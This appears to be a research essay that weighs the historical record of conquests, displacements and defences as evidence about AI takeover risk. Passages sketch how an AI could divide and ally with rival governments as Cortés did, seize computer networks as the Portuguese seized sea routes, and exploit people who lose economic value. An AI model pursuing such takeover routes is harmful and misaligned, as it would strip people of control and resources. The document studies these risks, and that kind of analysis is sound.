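If epidemics decided the American conquests, the conquests are much weaker evidence about capability. The Spaniards did not plan the epidemics or know how to cause one, and they would have had the same advantage if they had been worse strategists than the Aztecs. Barnett suggested that the real lesson might be about pandemics, because an AI could engineer one and software can't fall ill. In that case the disease would be a product of capability, unlike smallpox in 1520. But Cortés's victory is not evidence about whether an AI could make such a disease, which is a question for biologists.

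If the conquerors won mainly by exploiting divisions, the lesson about capability still largely holds. An AI might learn to be good at finding out who hates whom, making offers and keeping a coalition together, and it wouldn't need an army to start. People are at least as divided now as the peoples of Mexico were. An AI that advised several rival governments could be in a position like Cortés's, who dealt with peoples who distrusted each other more than they distrusted him. It would still need something to offer them, and its human allies would have the history of Tlaxcala as a warning.

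If steel and horses decided the conquests, by giving the Europeans a lead of thousands of years in military technology, then the conquests show that a very large lead can overcome very large numbers. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of weapons nobody has yet imagined better than Kokotajlo's AI with somewhat better software. An AI that had to fight with drones and computers much like its opponents' would be closer to the Portuguese in India than to Pizarro in Peru.

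Control of computer networks may be the nearest modern equivalent of Portuguese sea power. Afonso's record suggests that a small force with such control could seize valuable points and charge everyone who used them, but could not govern a large country. This is only partly reassuring, because a modern state depends on computers much more than Ming China depended on sea trade.

Restall's view that all three of his factors were necessary is the most hopeful for people, because defenders would not have to match an AI in everything. If an AI needed human allies as well as better technology to take over, denying it allies might be enough to stop it. If Devereaux is right that any one of several advantages could be overwhelming, closing one gap would help much less.

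Experience and surprise matter most if the first attack is decisive, as it was when the Spanish captured Atahualpa in an afternoon. An AI could study every recorded conquest, and one copy could pass on what it learned to the others. People can also learn from failed attacks if they survive them. The Ming used the year between their first and second battles with the Portuguese to get better guns.

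## How often the more capable side wins

To learn how often stronger groups displace weaker ones, we need lists of cases that include the stronger groups' failures. People who warn about AI takeover rarely mention one such failure, the Ming victory over the Portuguese in 1522.

### Wars between unequal powers

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) covers nearly 200 wars fought since 1800 between very unequal sides. Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's result because large powers usually have commitments elsewhere. A war qualified if the stronger side's halved result was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. Even after halving, the American result was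 about 50 times larger. Multiplying makes gaps look bigger than they are, since a country with 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times its soldiers would just qualify.

Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars* extends the count to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of 200 wars and the weaker side 28.5%, but the weaker side's share rose over time.

| Period | Unequal wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
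|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The last column is a little misleading, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. The Korean War, for instance, counts as a loss. The 1983–90 Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka does too, although the government crushed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

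The weaker side also had to keep winning. The Sioux won their war of 1865–68 against the United States and lost the one of 1876–77. The Boers of southern Africa beat Britain in 1880–81 and lost to it in 1902. A weaker side with a 28.5% chance of winning each war would win three in a row only about 2% of the time if the results were independent. They aren't independent, because a defeat sometimes persuades the stronger side to leave for good.

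A bigger problem is that population and number of soldiers measure size but leave out technology, planning and organisation, which make up most of capability. The list includes Japan as the weaker side in its victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and Israel as the weaker side in its 1967 victory. In all three wars the smaller side was probably more capable. Cortés would also count as a weak challenger if we compared only his own men with the Aztecs, and so would an AI with no soldiers. People who fear a takeover could therefore cite the 28.5% as easily as people who don't.

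The list also leaves out displacement without a major war, like that of the nawab of Oudh in 1801. Groups that expect to lose badly often give in, so those that fight tend to have a chance of winning. Arreguín-Toft adds that the records of many civil and colonial wars don't give the size of the forces. These gaps probably make the weaker side's record look better than it was.

### Why the weaker side sometimes wins

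Arreguín-Toft explains the results by the strategies the two sides used. A side using a direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually in battles between regular armies. A side using an indirect approach tries to break the enemy's will, through guerrilla warfare if it is the weaker side or by attacking civilians if it is the stronger. He argues that if both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's resources, but if they use opposite approaches, the war drags on and people in the stronger country lose patience. In his data, wars lasted 4.9 years on average when the sides used opposite approaches and 2.7 years when they used the same one.

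A table from the book, reproduced in a reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013), seems to support him. The weaker side won 63.6% of the 22 wars in which the two sides' approaches were opposite and 23.2% of the 151 in which they were the same. But this means the weaker side won about 14 wars that it should win according to the theory and about 35 that it should lose. Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article lists France's defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as wars in which the approaches were the same. It lists Vietnam that way too, although a footnote classifies that war as one of opposite approaches.

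Strategy explains even less of the trend. By his count, the two sides used opposite approaches in 5.9% of unequal wars in the first period and 22.2% in the last. Given how often the weaker side won each kind of war, this change should have raised its share of victories by about 7 percentage points, but its share rose by 39.

The book discusses several other explanations, including nationalism, the spread of modern small arms, the decline of authoritarian powers and superpower support for the weaker side. Most of these changes roughly coincided with the end of the European empires, so their effects are hard to separate. Andrew Mack had earlier argued that strong countries lose small wars because they have less at stake. None of this gives us reason to extend the trend to AI, which might have no voters to lose patience and might have a great deal at stake.

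### Neighbours with the same weapons

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used anthropologists' records of warfare among small societies in New Guinea to calculate how often groups disappeared. The rate varied from about 2% to 31% of groups per generation, depending on the region. A later review, *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, summarises their result as 10% of clans every 25 years, a rate at which half of all clans would disappear in about 165 years.

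In this research, extinction means that a group stopped existing as a unit. Most of its members usually survived. After a defeat they lost their land and independence, fled to relatives and in-laws in other groups or joined the winners, and soon became ordinary members of their new group. The New Guinea figures are therefore poor evidence about how often whole populations die, though they are good evidence that groups often lose everything they hold in common.

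They are also weaker evidence about capability than they first appear, because neighbouring clans had much the same weapons and crops, and a clan could lose because it was small, unlucky or short of allies. Soltis and colleagues calculated that a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through groups that had it replacing groups that didn't. Another review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, distinguishes this process from people copying a more successful group or moving to it, both of which can happen without conquest.

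Raymond Kelly's *The Nuer Conquest* (1985) closely examines one case in which organisation seems to have mattered. The Nuer and the Dinka are cattle-herding peoples in what is now South Sudan. In the early nineteenth century they lived in similar country and fought with the same kinds of spears, and there were more Dinka than Nuer. Over the next 60 or 70 years the Nuer expanded their territory from about 8,700 to 35,000 square miles, mostly by taking Dinka land.

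Kelly traces the Nuer expansion to marriage payments. A Nuer groom's family had to give the bride's family more cattle than a Dinka groom's family did, and had less freedom to give fewer in bad years. The Nuer therefore kept larger herds, which needed more grazing land, and raided the Dinka for both cattle and pasture. They could also bring more men to a fight, because Nuer communities united through male-line descent, which linked people over long distances. Dinka alliances depended more on sharing a wet-season camp, so they stayed smaller.

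The Nuer expansion into Dinka land is good evidence that a group can gain a lot of territory without better weapons or greater numbers. Some scholars, including the historian Douglas Johnson, give more weight to floods that forced people to move and to the many peaceful ties between the Nuer and Dinka. The Nuer also took in many Dinka as captives, spouses and migrants. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard thought that people of Dinka descent made up at least half of most Nuer tribes. Despite losing so much land, the Dinka are now the largest ethnic group in South Sudan.

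### Three defences that worked

Ethiopia kept its independence in 1896 with imported weapons. Over the previous two decades Menelik II, who became emperor in 1889, had acquired artillery and tens of thousands of modern rifles. French and Russian suppliers helped him partly because their governments wanted to frustrate Italy. Italy had also sent him rifles while it hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, faced about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean soldiers. The invaders had advanced overnight in separate columns with poor maps, and the Ethiopians defeated the columns one at a time, killing about 6,000 men. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

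Large numbers wouldn't have been enough without the rifles. Two years later, at Omdurman in Sudan, an army of about 50,000, armed with spears, swords and mostly older guns, attacked an Anglo-Egyptian force half its size. More than 10,000 of the attackers died, compared with about 50 of the defenders.

Ethiopia's advantage didn't last, because it made few modern weapons of its own. In 1935 Italy returned with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and it occupied the country until 1941. Arreguín-Toft counts the first war as a win for the weaker side and the second as a loss. His theory explains only the second result, because it predicts that the stronger side wins when regular armies fight in the open, as they did in both wars.

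Japan adopted the weapons of the powers that threatened it. In July 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near what is now Tokyo and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan couldn't match the ships' guns and agreed the next year. Treaties in 1858 limited its import duties and let foreign consuls try their own citizens. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought Western warships in 1863 and 1864, lost, and began buying Western weapons. Men from these domains led the overthrow of the old government in 1868.

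Japan's new government sent half its leaders abroad for almost two years to study other countries. It hired thousands of foreign experts, introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, and built arsenals, shipyards and railways. By 1894 it had persuaded Britain to give up its consular courts in Japan, and it was about to defeat China.

The reforms caused great hardship, especially for the samurai, the warrior class from which most of the reformers came. The government took away their stipends and their right to carry swords, and crushed a samurai revolt in 1877. Japan was also lucky, since the Western powers mostly wanted trade there and had wars and colonies to deal with elsewhere. Japan then used its new strength to displace others, taking Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910.

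The Mapuche of southern Chile held out longest. Spaniards began building towns in their territory in 1550. Three years later Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had looked after the Spanish governor's horses, led an attack that killed the governor. Spanish forces killed Lautaro in 1557, but the war continued. In 1598 the Mapuche killed another governor, and within a few years they had destroyed seven towns south of the Biobío River or forced the Spaniards to abandon them. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641. Chile conquered the region between the 1860s and 1883, with modern rifles, railways and the telegraph.

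Like the Maya of Yucatán, the Mapuche had no emperor to capture, and they had no capital or tax system for an invader to take over. Families and local communities ran their own affairs and chose leaders for a war, so a peace agreement with one community didn't bind the others. The Mapuche also captured and bred horses, and by the end of the sixteenth century they had a large and effective cavalry. Breeding gave them a way to replenish their horses that Ethiopia didn't have for its rifles.

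### Could people defend themselves against AI in these ways?

Using some AI systems to resist others would be the equivalent of importing weapons. Rival developers already sell AI to anyone who can pay, and a government could use one company's system to look for sabotage by another's. But a defensive AI that could plan and act would be less dependable than Menelik's rifles in one respect, because it could join the attacker, as a hired soldier could. People would need good reason to think it wouldn't, and systems trained in similar ways might share the same faults.

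People would need time to copy an AI's discoveries. Japan had about forty years to copy Western technology, which improved slowly enough for Japan to catch up. If people took three years to master each AI advance and a new one arrived every year, they would have mastered four of the twelve advances after twelve years. People also can't copy some of what makes an AI capable, such as its speed. Copying as a defence therefore depends on slowing AI down or getting AI to help people learn much faster.

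Humanity already has some of the Mapuche's advantages. It has no single ruler to capture, and people live almost everywhere. But many people depend on a few electricity grids, payment networks and cloud computing companies. Manual controls, local stores of food and fuel, and equipment that works without the internet would make it harder for an AI to defeat everyone at once. Open-weight models are perhaps the closest equivalent to the Mapuche's horses, because anyone with suitable computers can keep and copy them without a supplier. But they are just as available to people who want to misuse them.

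Decentralisation also makes it harder to agree on precautions. The Mapuche had no leader who could have surrendered for everyone or stopped every community from trading with the Spaniards. If avoiding an AI takeover requires that nobody build a certain kind of system, a world of independent governments and companies is badly suited to ensuring that.

Wearing the attacker down may be the least promising defence. Arreguín-Toft notes that guerrillas have to leave their farms, towns and families within the enemy's reach, so their strategy assumes some restraint on the other side. In 1900 the Boer commanders were divided over whether to surrender, and faith in British civility helped persuade them to go on fighting. The British won the war, and put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. An AI that didn't care about human lives might show even less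 restraint. But it might still give up if winning did it too much harm. Strikes or sabotage could do AI systems real harm as long as they need people to run power stations and make computer chips.

### Turning historical records into probabilities

Using one of these records as the probability of an AI takeover involves a lot of judgement, as Freitas-Groff's 2023 exercise shows. He looked for evidence on the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and on the share of the resources now available to humans that it would control. He used six reference classes, and their averages for the first fifty years differed widely.

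| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Lowest and highest estimates | Share of resources AI controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more intelligent or otherwise newly capable species appears | 6.7% | 0 to 67% | 6% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% | no estimate |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% | 31% |
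| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | almost 0 to 59% | no estimate |
| Governments and companies | no estimate | no estimate | 20% |

He usually treated a share of past cases as a probability. About half of the world's species of large animals died out after humans reached them, which gives a 50% chance that a species will disappear when a more intelligent one arrives. He applied this figure to humans facing AI. But no other living great ape seems to have driven a species extinct. Counting all eight great ape species as intelligent newcomers lowers the average to 6.25%, and counting all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.11%. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of about 450, depending on which animals we compare AI to.

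Dividing by eight seems wrong if the question is about superhuman AI. It treats an AI as being as likely to resemble orangutans as humans, although such an AI would by definition be better than humans at planning and inventing. Using humans alone has a different problem, because we would be picking the one ape known to have caused extinctions.

Humans took tens of thousands of years to cause these extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also had to decide how quickly AI would act. He gave equal weight to two assumptions. The first was that AI would move at the same pace as humans and cause no extinctions in fifty years. The second was that its pace would depend on how much computation it performed, and that within fifty years it could perform as much as humanity had over those millennia.

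Freitas-Groff had to use a different method for inventions, since none has caused human extinction. He counted about ten categories of invention that someone might reasonably have expected to cause it. He used a standard statistical starting assumption, which puts the average risk at 50% before any evidence. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk for the next one is 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*), which is 1 in 22, or 4.5%, for ten. Counting individual inventions instead of categories gives about 90 cases and a risk of about 0.5%. Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates should perhaps be treated as an upper limit, because the starting assumption is so pessimistic. However, nobody would be alive to record an invention that had wiped out humanity, so the lack of recorded extinctions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

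Depending on how he combined the classes, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the share of humanity's current resources under AI control from 5% to 60%. His averages were between about 0.03% and 4% for extinction and between about 16% and 26% for resources. The extinction averages are far apart mainly because he used both ordinary and geometric averages, and geometric averages give more influence to very small numbers. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric average is 0.1%.

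He chose the weights by judgement, giving the most to the species class and the next most to known extinction threats. He considered the other classes much less informative. The species class gives an extinction risk more than 1,000 times higher than the known threats do, so reversing these two weights would give a much lower answer. He invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and try their own weights.

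The figures for resources are harder to interpret. They estimate how much AI would control rather than the chance of an AI takeover, and Freitas-Groff notes that such control could be good for humanity. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. People use about half of the world's land, but humans and their livestock make up only 0.016% of living matter by weight. The class for governments and companies counts the roughly 99.9% of people who are citizens of some country, but citizenship doesn't mean that they have all lost control of their lives.

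The calculations also contain errors. For instance, the average share of resources in the class based on AI so far is about 31%, below his lowest estimate for that class, 34%. He calls the exercise, which is from 2023, rough and says its numbers should be a starting point. The record of large-animal extinctions has hardly changed since then, but the AI class relied on a handful of deaths linked to AI and on automation forecasts that are now several years old.

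In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. From the overall pattern he estimated that an event killing 10% of humanity has about a 5% chance of happening in any 25 years. He then added 10 percentage points for AI, so two-thirds of his 15% total comes from his own judgement about AI rather than from the historical record.

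Steinhardt added so much because he thinks AI shares features with the causes of past disasters. It can copy itself, as a disease can, and it may be able to coordinate, as armies do. This comparison is more useful than most because it looks at what caused the damage. He left open whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction. The closest study he found looked at the victims instead, and concluded that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out.

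## What became of the groups that were displaced

Some defeated peoples kept their rulers and most of their land, while others lost nearly everything. Assadi thinks victors rarely took everything, and that doing so was often irrational even for them. If he is right, an AI that pursued only its own interests would usually have reason to leave people with something.

Filan doubted this when they discussed it on his podcast. He thought conquerors such as the Romans had often at least enslaved the people they defeated. Assadi asked whether the Romans took most of the land in Gaul or enslaved everyone there. They did neither, but ancient writers claimed that Julius Caesar enslaved a million Gauls, and even a fraction of that number would support Filan's point. Even a people that loses nine-tenths of its land hasn't suffered total expropriation, so it is more useful to ask how much each group kept,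 and why.

### Indian princes

When British rule in India ended in 1947, about 565 Indian princes still ruled their own states, which covered about 40% of the country and held about 23% of its people. The princes collected taxes and ran their own courts, but they couldn't make war or deal with foreign governments, and they found it hard to refuse British officials' advice.

Assadi's example is Hyderabad, whose rulers kept their state until 1948, though not all of it. In 1853 the East India Company made the ruler hand over the administration of Berar, a rich cotton-growing province, to pay for troops. Independent India, not Britain, finally took Hyderabad by sending in its army.

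Some princes may have survived because they had little that Britain wanted. *The Long-term Impact of Colonial Rule* (Iyer, 2002) found that the British concentrated their annexations on areas with high agricultural potential. The population figures fit this, since they imply British territory was more than twice as densely populated as the princes' states.

The princes also became more useful to Britain after 1857. In the years before, the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, had annexed several states whose rulers died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise adopted sons. Much of northern India rebelled in 1857, but most princes stayed loyal or neutral. Britain promised to annex no more of their land and began to recognise adopted heirs, and it largely kept these promises for ninety years. India's 1950 constitution guaranteed annual payments to the princes who had given up their states,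 but the government abolished the payments in 1971.

Keeping a local ruler may have helped ordinary people too. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010) compared areas under direct British rule with areas under princes. A simple comparison would be misleading because the British had picked the better land. Iyer avoided this problem by using Dalhousie's policy of annexing states whose rulers died without a natural heir, since having an heir was largely a matter of luck. After independence, the areas Britain had ruled directly had fewer schools, health centres and roads.

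### Aztec nobles and Tlaxcala

Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility because this made Mexico easier to run, which is partly right. Cortés hanged the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, in 1525. But he gave Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the town of Tacuba and the tribute its people paid, and descendants of her brother Pedro became counts in Spain. Mexico was still paying pensions to Moctezuma's heirs in the early 1930s. In many other towns, the Spaniards left local nobles in office to collect tribute and organise labour.

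Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, did better than most. In 1535 the king promised never to hand it over to a private Spaniard. It had its own native council, which sent delegations to Spain to defend its privileges. It still had to pay tribute in maize, and Spanish ranchers gradually moved onto some of its land. Tlaxcala is now a state of Mexico.

Most people in central Mexico had no such privileges. Under the *encomienda* system, the Crown gave individual Spaniards the right to a town's tribute and, at first, its labour. Later, officials made towns send a share of their men each week to work on farms, buildings and mines. Estimates of the region's population in 1519 range from about 5 million to 25 million. By the early seventeenth century only 1 or 2 million native people remained.

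Epidemics caused most of these deaths, and overwork, hunger and forced resettlement made the epidemics deadlier. Tlaxcala also lost most of its people, so its favourable agreement with the victor did not protect it from disease.

### The Cherokee

The Cherokee lived in and around the southern Appalachians, in what are now Georgia and neighbouring states. Assadi contrasts two American policies towards them. Thomas Jefferson, president from 1801 to 1809, wanted Native Americans to replace hunting with modern farming. They would then need much less land, and the United States could acquire the rest through what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". Andrew Jackson, president from 1829 to 1837, broke earlier agreements and began expelling Native Americans. Assadi thinks Jefferson's policy was working, and that Jackson's was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States.

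The two policies had more in common than this suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would buy out all Native American land in the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The next year Jefferson privately recommended letting influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts so they would have to sell land to repay them.

Jefferson's policy also made many Cherokees less willing to sell their land, which he hadn't intended. Many took up farming and weaving, and the richest bought enslaved Africans to work their plantations. In 1821 Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith, completed a writing system for their language, and by 1828 they had a newspaper and a constitution modelled partly on the American one. Successful farmers didn't want to sell their farms, and in the 1820s the Cherokee government refused to give up any more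 land.

Georgia then extended its laws over Cherokee territory and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in court. Prospectors poured in after a gold strike in about 1829. Federal soldiers were driving miners off Cherokee land in 1830, until Jackson withdrew them at Georgia's request. This counts against Assadi's view that the government lacked the police to keep intruders out. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to white settlers by lottery.

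In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without permission from their government, signed a treaty exchanging the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Most Cherokees objected, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokees who remained. Perhaps 4,000 died in the camps, on the journey west or soon afterwards. The survivors rebuilt their government, and the Cherokee Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens.

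Assadi is right that removal was expensive. The Seminoles of Florida fought it for seven years, and that war alone cost the United States more than $30 million. But the historian Claudio Saunt estimates that in the 1830s the government spent about $75 million expelling Native Americans and received nearly $80 million from selling their land. White planters then made fortunes growing cotton on it. Removal was a terrible injustice, but it seems to have profited the people who wanted it. As for trust, western tribes kept signing treaties until Congress ended the practice in 1871, perhaps because they had few alternatives.

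Assadi said the United States should have policed the settlers who were stealing Cherokee land. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the country to police its own president.

### Aboriginal Tasmanians

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited the victor. Britain began settling the island in 1803. Aboriginal Tasmanians had been cut off from mainland Australia for roughly 10,000 years and had lost some of their ancestors' technology, though how much is disputed.

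Nobody counted Tasmania's Aboriginal population at the time, and estimates for the period before colonisation range from 800 to 20,000. In *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024) worked backwards from the number of survivors. Using records of captures, deaths and sightings, they found that at least 311 people were alive in January 1831. They then estimated what share of the original population would have survived until then, given disease, falling birth rates and the loss of land.

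In the model with the lowest population estimate, the 311 people left were 8.08% of the original population, which was therefore about 3,850. Two other models add deaths from a severe form of scabies, which lowers the surviving share to 4.58% and 3.08% and raises the original population to about 6,800 and 10,100. The survival rate is uncertain, and a difference of five percentage points changes the population estimate by a factor of about 2.6. *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803–1871* uses a figure of 6,000 for the original population and estimates that just over 100 people were living in exile on a smaller island by 1835.

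The size of the original population affects the dispute over what destroyed it. The historian Lyndall Ryan estimates that colonists killed 878 Aboriginal people between 1823 and 1834, in the Black War. This would be 23% of an original population of 3,850 but only 9% of 10,100. Larger population estimates leave more deaths for disease to explain.

Five outbreaks of lung disease in Tasmania between 1829 and 1833 killed between 16% and 55% of the people in the affected groups. Smallpox never reached the island, as far as anyone knows. Very few children were born, partly because sealers and settlers had spread sexually transmitted diseases. At the Flinders Island settlement, where the government sent most of the survivors, 54 women of childbearing age had 15 babies in ten years, about a quarter of the rate needed to keep the population stable.

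Byard and Maxwell-Stewart argue that disease and dispossession can't be neatly separated. Colonists took the coasts where Aboriginal people gathered shellfish and the grasslands where they hunted. Hungry people have weaker immune systems and fewer children, so colonisation could kill them "without a gun ever being fired". Historians disagree about whether to call what happened genocide, mainly because they disagree about what the colonial government intended.

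Several historians dispute Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In The Conversation in 2014, Ryan describes a verbal treaty between the governor, George Arthur, and the Aboriginal leader Mannalargenna, under which Aboriginal people would leave Tasmania for an island in Bass Strait and the government would look after them there. The historian Henry Reynolds also argues that several leaders negotiated what was in effect a peace treaty. Higgins (2006) accepts Reynolds's argument and examines how far Arthur took part in making such a treaty, but allows that Arthur may never have concluded one. Keith Windschuttle, a critic of both Ryan and Reynolds, denies that the Tasmanians were politically capable of making a treaty.

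The evidence favours Ryan and Reynolds's view that negotiation was possible, because government negotiators, including Aboriginal ones, persuaded fighters to surrender. The greater problem was that the Tasmanians couldn't make the government keep its side of the agreement. In the ten years from 1832, 161 people died at the Flinders Island settlement, and only seven children born there lived to their first birthday.

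Assadi also told Filan that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", although he mentioned a small population of mixed descent. Thousands of people now identify as Aboriginal Tasmanians. Many descend from women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands. The sealers had abducted some of these women. Nobody speaks the original languages fluently, but a revived language draws on surviving word lists.

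### Farmers and foragers in ancient Europe

Ancient DNA provides evidence about displacements that nobody recorded. Farming reached Europe from what is now Turkey around 6500 BC. Archaeologists long debated whether Europe's foragers had learned to farm or whether farmers had moved in. DNA from skeletons shows that farmers moved in across most of the continent.

Farmers almost completely replaced foragers in central Europe. The people who brought farming there in about 5500 BC had only around 5% forager ancestry. In the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, however, Iñigo Olalde and colleagues found that people still had about 50% forager ancestry around 3000 BC, long after farmers had settled nearby. Women from farming communities seem to have joined local groups, which adopted some farming but kept fishing and hunting.

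A change in ancestry doesn't by itself show violence, because a group that has more surviving children will eventually outnumber its neighbours. Suppose 1,000 farmers settle beside 1,000 foragers, and the farmer population grows by 1% a year while the forager population stays the same. After 300 years there are about 19,800 farmers. If everyone then intermarries, their descendants have about 5% forager ancestry, even though nobody has killed or expelled anyone.

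Injuries on skeletons are better evidence of violence. At Talheim in Germany, around 5000 BC, attackers killed 34 people, mostly with stone axes, and threw them into a pit. But the victims were farmers, and the attackers probably were too. The share of forager ancestry in central Europe also rose over the next two thousand years, so some foragers must have survived nearby and later joined farming communities.

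Mixed ancestry doesn't prove that relations were peaceful. Tasmania's Bass Strait families have both European and Aboriginal ancestry, but genetic evidence alone can't show which of the Aboriginal women they descend from were abducted.

### Four explanations for what the losers kept

These cases suggest four things that might have protected the defeated peoples: the victor needed their labour, they had leaders who could bargain, they could use the victor's courts, or the victor didn't want their land for its own people. There are too few cases to prove which mattered most, but enough to show where each explanation fails.

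| Group | Victor needed their labour or taxes | Had leaders who could bargain | Could use the victor's courts | Victor wanted the land for its own people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian princes and their subjects | Yes | Yes | Seldom | No | Princes kept their states until after 1947 |
| Tlaxcala | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Kept its council and much of its land, lost most of its people |
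| Other peoples of central Mexico | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Mostly stayed, did forced labour, lost most of their people |
| Cherokee | No | Yes | Yes, with little effect | Yes | Lost nearly all their eastern land, survived as a nation |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Very little | Yes, in small groups | Only in theory | Yes | Lost their land, almost died out |

What happened to a weaker group seems to have depended a great deal on whether the stronger group needed its labour. Spain in Mexico and Britain in India lived off the work of the people they ruled. White settlers in Georgia and Tasmania had workers other than the native people. Georgia's planters used enslaved Africans, and Britain sent at least 73,500 convicts to Tasmania in fifty years.

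Assadi also gives the example of a Mongol plan to kill the people of conquered northern China and turn their fields into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser, persuaded the Mongols to tax them instead. The story comes mainly from accounts that praise Yelü, so it may exaggerate both the danger and his role. It still shows how a victor could decide that taxpayers were worth more than empty land.

Being needed does little to protect people who can be replaced. The Spaniards made the Taíno of Hispaniola mine gold and grow food. The Taíno numbered at least 100,000 when Columbus arrived in 1492, and perhaps several times that. About 26,000 were left in 1514, and by the middle of the century a few hundred remained under Spanish control. As the Taíno died, the Spaniards replaced them with captives from other islands and then from Africa.

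Having leaders who could bargain helped the princes and Tlaxcala, but it didn't save the Cherokees' land. The Cherokees had an elected government, a written constitution and skilled lawyers, but the United States bypassed that government by signing a treaty with a minority of Cherokees. Leaders seem to have been most useful when the victor needed something from them, such as Tlaxcala's warriors or the princes' loyalty in 1857. Cherokee leaders had little to offer that white Georgians wanted as much as the land.

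Assadi considers a shared legal system the most important factor. Evidence from Mexico partly supports him. By the 1590s native people there had a special court, which they paid for through a small tax, and they sometimes won cases against Spanish landowners. The Crown had its own reason to enforce these judgments, because it didn't want the conquistadors' descendants to become too powerful.

The Cherokees won in court, but the president and the state of Georgia both wanted them gone. In Tasmania, Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared in 1824 that British law protected Aboriginal people, yet the authorities only ever prosecuted one colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. According to the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, the government granted 250,000 acres in the north-west to the Van Diemen's Land Company, whose manager, Edward Curr, was also the magistrate. Anyone with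 a complaint against the company's men would have had to take it to Curr, their own manager. A shared legal system therefore protects the weaker side only if someone powerful is willing to enforce the law against the stronger side.

What the victors wanted the land for best explains which groups could stay on it. Britain wanted India's fertile land, but it also wanted Indian farmers to keep working it and paying taxes. In Georgia and Tasmania, colonists wanted the land without its inhabitants. Tasmania's grasslands were especially attractive because Aboriginal people had kept them open for centuries by burning them. By 1830, about 680,000 sheep grazed on the island.

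Whether a victor gains by expelling people depends on the value of both their labour and their land. Suppose a village pays 40 a year in taxes. If sheep on the same land would earn only 30, the victor does better by leaving the villagers alone. If sheep would earn 60, the victor gains 20 a year by expelling the villagers, unless the expulsion costs more than that. Resistance can therefore protect people by making expulsion more expensive. In 1830 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 men across Tasmania to drive out the remaining Aboriginal fighters, and they caught only two people and killed two more. But the resistance came too late, because colonists already had most of the land they wanted.

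This calculation also weakens the claim, which Assadi often makes, that total expropriation is irrational. It was cruel and sometimes cost the victors more than they expected, but where settlers wanted the land and had other workers, taking everything could make them richer. Assadi himself thinks Jefferson's plan, which would have taken perhaps 90% of the Cherokees' land, was economically rational. He told Filan that if humans denied AIs all rights and a war followed, people might "end up like the Cherokees", with less than they were supposed to get but still something.

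### Horses

Matthew Lowenstein, a historian of China and a fellow at the Hoover Institution, uses horses to show what can happen to a group once its labour loses its value. In an interview with the institution, he said that the Industrial Revolution was at first very good for horses, although some people had expected canals, railways and bicycles to replace them. Trains took over long journeys, but they also helped the economy grow, and people needed more horses to move goods and passengers at either end of the line.

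This lasted until engines could do nearly everything a horse could. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. The number has since risen to more than 6 million, mostly because people enjoy riding.

Lowenstein attributes the decline in horses and mules to the cost of keeping them rather than to any hostility from their owners. In the 1910s, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for these animals. Once tractors could do the work, farmers could use that land to grow food for sale. People were fond of horses, but not fond enough to give up so much land for them. The number of animals fell mostly because owners bred fewer, though they also sent many to slaughter. Lowenstein expects AIs with goals of their own to have the same incentive to use land and energy that people need to survive.

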